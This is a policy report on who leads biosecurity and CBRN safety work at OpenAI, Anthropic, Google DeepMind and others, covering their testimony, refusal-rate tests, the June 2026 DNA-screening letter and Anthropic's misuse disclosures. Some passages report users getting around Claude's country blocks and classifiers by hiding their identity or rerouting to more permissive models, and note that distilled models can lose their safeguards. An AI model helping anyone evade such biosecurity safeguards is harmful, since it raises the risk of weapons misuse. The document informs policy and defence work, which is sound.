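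Anthropic's Frontier Red Team blog covers biology, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Of six articles there from June to November 2025, one was about biological risk and three were about cybersecurity. Published articles are a poor measure of the team's effort, because the team has good reason to keep biological results private. Still, Graham's role resembles that of OpenAI's former head of Preparedness more than that of a biosecurity specialist.

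Jared Kaplan was responsible for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, when the company first applied its ASL-3 protections. This may be out of date, because such posts can change hands quickly. OpenAI has changed both its head of safety systems and its head of Preparedness since then.

Tarun Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic. It is less clear who leads the company's work on biological safeguards. Anthropic has advertised for a research manager in this area, but whoever got that job may not lead all of the work.

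### Google DeepMind

Dawn Bloxwich is the person most clearly identified with this work at Google DeepMind. Her team reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, according to OODA Loop's *'All it will take is one screw-up'*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The report appeared around the start of September 2026, since Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) covered it on 3 September. OODA Loop attributed a remark about vaccines and weapons to Bloxwich, while Semafor attributed what appears to be the same remark to a Google DeepMind "researcher", which could easily be read as meaning a laboratory scientist.

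CBRN evaluation is a separate job. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind was still advertising for a principal virologist to do part of it, but that person would not necessarily lead the whole evaluation programme.

### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's best-known biosecurity work comes from its researchers. Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, has a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist, worked on machine learning for protein engineering during his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. In October 2025, they and their co-authors published a study in *Science* showing that AI protein-design tools had exposed a weakness in DNA synthesis screening and that software updates could largely fix it.

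The study is about a defence that protects everyone, whichever AI model an attacker uses. It is not evidence that Horvitz or Wittmann tests Microsoft's own models for CBRN risk or decides whether to release them. Natasha Crampton is probably closer to those decisions, as the executive responsible for Microsoft's AI policies. She held the company's seat on the board of the Frontier Model Forum in December 2025.

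Meta and Amazon both have safety frameworks that cover chemical and biological weapons. Polina Zvyagina of Meta and Nicole Foster of Amazon sat on the same board and can reasonably speak for their companies on safety policy, but their board seats don't show who runs the tests.

### Post-holders as of December 2026

The last column gives the date of the evidence that each person held the post, because several of these jobs have changed hands within a year. "Unnamed" marks work that OpenAI has described publicly without naming a leader. "Not identified" is a weaker claim, because the employer may have named the leader publicly.

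| Person | Employer | Part of the work led | Background | Start date | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saachi Jain | OpenAI | All safety work, including biological and chemical risk | Led safety teams at OpenAI | July 2026, as interim head | August 2026 |
| Mia Glaese | OpenAI | Research and safety, above Jain | Earlier post at OpenAI | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Unnamed | OpenAI | Biological and chemical research | Not public | By August 2026 | August 2026 |
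| Yunyun Wang | OpenAI | Life sciences products | Not identified | By April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Unnamed | OpenAI | Rosalind Biodefense | Not public | By May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Yo Shavit | OpenAI Foundation | Talks on the SecureBio grant | National security policy at OpenAI | After May 2025 | 2026 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI Foundation | Talks on the SecureBio grant | Co-founder of OpenAI | After May 2025 | 2026 |
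| Logan Graham | Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Adviser to the British prime minister | November 2022 | May 2026 |
| Jared Kaplan | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Co-founder and chief science officer | October 2024 | May 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic | National security policy | White House official | Not identified | Undated profile |
| Not identified | Anthropic | Biological safeguards | – | – | – |
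| Dawn Bloxwich | Google DeepMind | Investigation of suspicious use | Not identified | By September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Not identified | Google DeepMind | CBRN evaluation | – | – | – |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Research on DNA synthesis screening | Medicine and computer science | Not identified | October 2025 |
| Bruce Wittmann | Microsoft | Research on DNA synthesis screening | Machine learning for protein engineering | Not identified | October 2025 |
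| Not identified | Meta | CBRN testing | – | – | – |
| Not identified | Amazon | CBRN testing | – | – | – |

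## What they have told Congress and the public since mid-2025

### Jack Clark on DeepSeek

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified in June 2025 to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing was about competition with China, and biological weapons came up in a comparison of American and Chinese models. In a follow-up question, Representative Haley Stevens summarised Clark's testimony that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would answer questions about biological weapons even when the person asking plainly meant harm, while American models such as Claude "consistently refuse".

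In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) reported that the Frontier Red Team had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of R1, which refused 4 of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, about three times as many but still only about half of the questions. Clark did not say whether the test included the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude Opus 4, which might have blocked more.

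He also told the committee that DeepSeek's models lacked the capabilities to create materially new national security risks. He was worried about a later model that would comply as readily as R1 but be much more capable. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it would test for such risks.

Clark asked Congress to tighten export controls on AI chips, and to strengthen and make permanent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models for national security risks. Export controls would also hold back one of Anthropic's competitors, which bears on how much weight to give the evidence offered for them. Clark argued for stronger government testing, which would apply to Anthropic too, because the company has limited national security expertise compared with the government.

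### Anthropic's case for worrying about biology

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published an unsigned essay, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, addressed to a sceptic who wonders why the makers of general-purpose models single out biology. Anthropic gave two reasons. An attack with a virus, unlike one with most other weapons, could spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory equipment have also removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack, so a lack of know-how makes up a larger share of those that remain.

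A model might supply that know-how better than the internet, because it can sort reliable information from unreliable and help someone who is stuck. Anthropic described the danger as unlikely but very severe, and admitted that its staff disagree about how large the danger is.

Anthropic's main evidence was a set of planning trials, including the one behind its decision to apply ASL-3. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet, and made fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and the company took the change as a warning sign.

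Anthropic also disclosed a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of an obstacle than many believe.

Eight people doing easy tasks can't establish that. If novices can manage with the internet alone, the barrier is lower than sceptics think, but a model also helps them less.

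Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a large laboratory trial meant to give a better answer on whether AI can help non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks. The Forum and the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio jointly funded the trial, and Anthropic is a co-sponsor. The group without a model matters as much as the group with one, because its results show how far a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. So far, models have helped novices far more on tests of knowledge than in laboratory work, where novices often miss a model's mistakes or don't know what to ask next.

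### Two hearings on 17 December 2025

Two House committees held hearings involving AI on 17 December 2025. The Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held one of them, on AI and biosecurity. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* includes answers from two witnesses, neither of whom spoke for a frontier AI company. Jassi Pannu is a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who previously worked at Google AI. McKnight works on detecting pathogens in samples from places such as airports, and described software that estimates whether someone has genetically engineered an organism.

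Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, pointed out that AI companies may report the results of their safety evaluations to CAISI, but no federal law requires it. Pannu was more concerned about models trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences. Developers often release these models without even basic safety assessments, and their risks get less attention than those of chatbots. Some of these models could eventually help an expert design something worse than anything in nature.

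Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI decide which biological models need oversight, and to give it the resources to track chatbots, agents and laboratory robots. Pannu also asked for controls on a narrow set of hazardous biological data, biosafety rules that cover AI-designed organisms, and a law on gene synthesis. The heads of the AI companies took up the request for a gene synthesis law six months later.

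The other hearing was about cybersecurity. Logan Graham testified as head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and named biosecurity as one of the team's three areas of work, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president for security engineering, also testified, as did the head of a quantum-security company and a cybersecurity investor.

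He leads the team that tests Claude for biological risk, but the hearing was on another subject. The rest of his opening statement was about a hacking campaign that Anthropic had attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. He estimated that the attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work. He asked for faster government testing of models, better sharing of intelligence about misuse, and more help for cyber defenders. The first two would apply equally to biology, but he did not say so.

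### The sceptics, and what the companies answered

In April 2026, the New York Times published conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons with scientists. The Star's reprint of the investigation, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), includes sceptics' arguments that chatbots repeat information already on the internet, that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on experience, and that the benefits to humanity easily outweigh any small added risk.

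Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. The sceptics make a similar argument, but Anthropic's essay attributes the danger less to any single fact than to having an assistant to put the facts together. Both can be true, because a particular conversation can be harmless even if the model that produced it could do more. The companies therefore can't use the lack of detail in these conversations to show that the risk from their models is under control.

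Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. The Times also cited a new report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests.

The sceptics' case is strongest on laboratory skill, where the evidence of uplift is thinnest. It is weaker on information, because people with Claude did better in the planning trials than people with the internet.

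### The June 2026 letter

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and signatories. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation. Amazon is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum without a signatory.

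The signatories want the requirement to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as sellers of DNA and RNA. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace an order the sellers had failed to catch, including one that looked harmless on its own. The signatories asked Congress to act in the current session.

They were more careful about AI than much of the coverage was. They wrote that models now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, but called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They based their argument on the trend. Semafor summarised their argument as a warning that AI systems could be used to make deadly pathogens, leaving out the qualification.

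Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter to the White House science office dated 24 June. The letter cites the appeal and warns that some sellers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early in 2026 that would require sellers to screen both orders and customers.

The letter is open to criticism because the AI companies asked Congress to regulate another industry, and none of the signatories' requests would bind an AI developer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* that the companies wanted protection from a threat their own technology had helped create.

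The letter gives part of their answer: scientists and governments have recognised the case for screening for decades, and it holds whatever one thinks of AI. Executives at DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed. Many of the largest sellers already screen voluntarily, so a law would mostly burden competitors who don't. This is a good argument for screening, but it doesn't explain the silence about models.

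The complaint is less fair when applied to everything the companies have said. Dario Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023, and Clark and Graham both asked for more government testing in 2025. But in his written answers, Clark didn't say what should happen when a model fails a test, which is when a rule would start to cost a developer money.

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified about cybersecurity to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on the day of the letter. He noted in a footnote that the Forum's members share information about CBRN threats as well as cyber risks. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) declined to advocate any policy because the Forum has a rule against lobbying.

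One of his points still matters for biology. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer releases the new model openly, anyone can use it. Clark had described the same combination as a future danger from DeepSeek. Neither screening by American companies nor bans on individual accounts would prevent it. DNA synthesis screening would still work, because an attacker would need physical material whichever model had helped.

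### Google DeepMind's position

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said that Google would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She said that no model had reached that level, citing tests that Google runs throughout development.

OpenAI and Anthropic had applied their stricter biological safeguards a year earlier, as a precaution. King was saying that Google's models had not crossed a threshold, and the companies' thresholds differ. The earlier date therefore doesn't show that Google was behind or that its models were weaker. An outsider can't easily tell whether the companies disagree about the danger or only about how much proof to wait for.

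Google also reported more than 15 partnerships over the past year with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* noted that Google had named only a handful, including the UK AI Security Institute and the Francis Crick Institute.

In interviews with the Financial Times published around the start of September, people at the AI companies and outside experts described a wider effort to test and restrict biological capabilities. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind called much of what happens in chemistry and biology "very dual use", according to OODA Loop. Testing is harder than in cybersecurity, where a company can try out an attack on a computer. Semafor reported that one AI safety expert warned of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a sudden jump like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model.

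### Anthropic's blocked accounts

Later that month, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the most concrete evidence any of the companies has given. It describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The users had got around Anthropic's blocks on certain countries and hidden who they were. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

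The cases show how much a company's safeguards can do alone. In one, a classifier blocked a request, and investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and rerouted the platform's biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. In another, a researcher working on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave the researcher mostly clerical help.

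Anthropic's classifiers largely allowed the toxin research. The company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but this was expert work on new compounds that could also lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow beneficial work and also prevent harm if it can't identify a user's intent. It argued that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

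Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has spoken publicly about a project planned for a military research institute. He said he did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but he called the institute's involvement concerning, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, went further and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic's evidence shows that scientists in blocked countries hide their identities to use American models and that some of their research is dangerous, but it doesn't establish that they are state-sponsored weapons developers. Weber's recommendation to restrict such tools to trusted researchers matches Anthropic's and doesn't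 depend on his stronger claim.

In a wider search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure intensified the debate over slowing AI down. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, took a lesson from it that Anthropic had not intended. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, he objected that the country was relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. The disclosure supports his objection, because users refused by one company turned to its competitors.

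### Congress without the companies, and the Security Council with them

A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity on 16 September 2026. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists three witnesses, none from an AI developer: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins.

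A week later, Amodei and Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Headlines such as *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) focused on the proposed ban, but international law already prohibits biological weapons, however someone makes them. Verification and common testing standards would change more. They would also apply to Amodei's own company, which responds to the complaint about the June letter.

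The American government opposed new global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control did not justify such constraints.

### Panjabi's triggers

On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, companies are to strengthen their internal controls on risks including biosecurity, with monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Three days later, Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, objected that the agreement lets the companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

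Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argued that setting a trigger in advance guards against both ignoring a real emergency and overreacting to a false one. He gave an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They found no unusual rise in cases and did not alert the president.

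For AI and biology he proposed three:

| What Panjabi is watching for | What he wants in place |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA seller, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
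| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA sellers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of synthesis machines |

The companies could answer that they already work this way. Their safety frameworks list triggers and the actions that follow, and both Anthropic and OpenAI acted on theirs in 2025 before they were certain their models had crossed a threshold. Panjabi's criticism about who decides still holds, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and nothing obliges the government to act when a model crosses a threshold.

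His own scheme has a gap, though, because most of its actions are needed to detect the triggers that are supposed to prompt them. Nobody will notice an AI-generated sequence in a DNA order, for example, unless screening and tracing are already in place. His scheme is therefore mainly a case for building detection systems now. The Forum's laboratory study is one of the few projects that could set off the third trigger, but the industry that would receive its results has made no public commitment about how it would respond. Panjabi noted that the bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.
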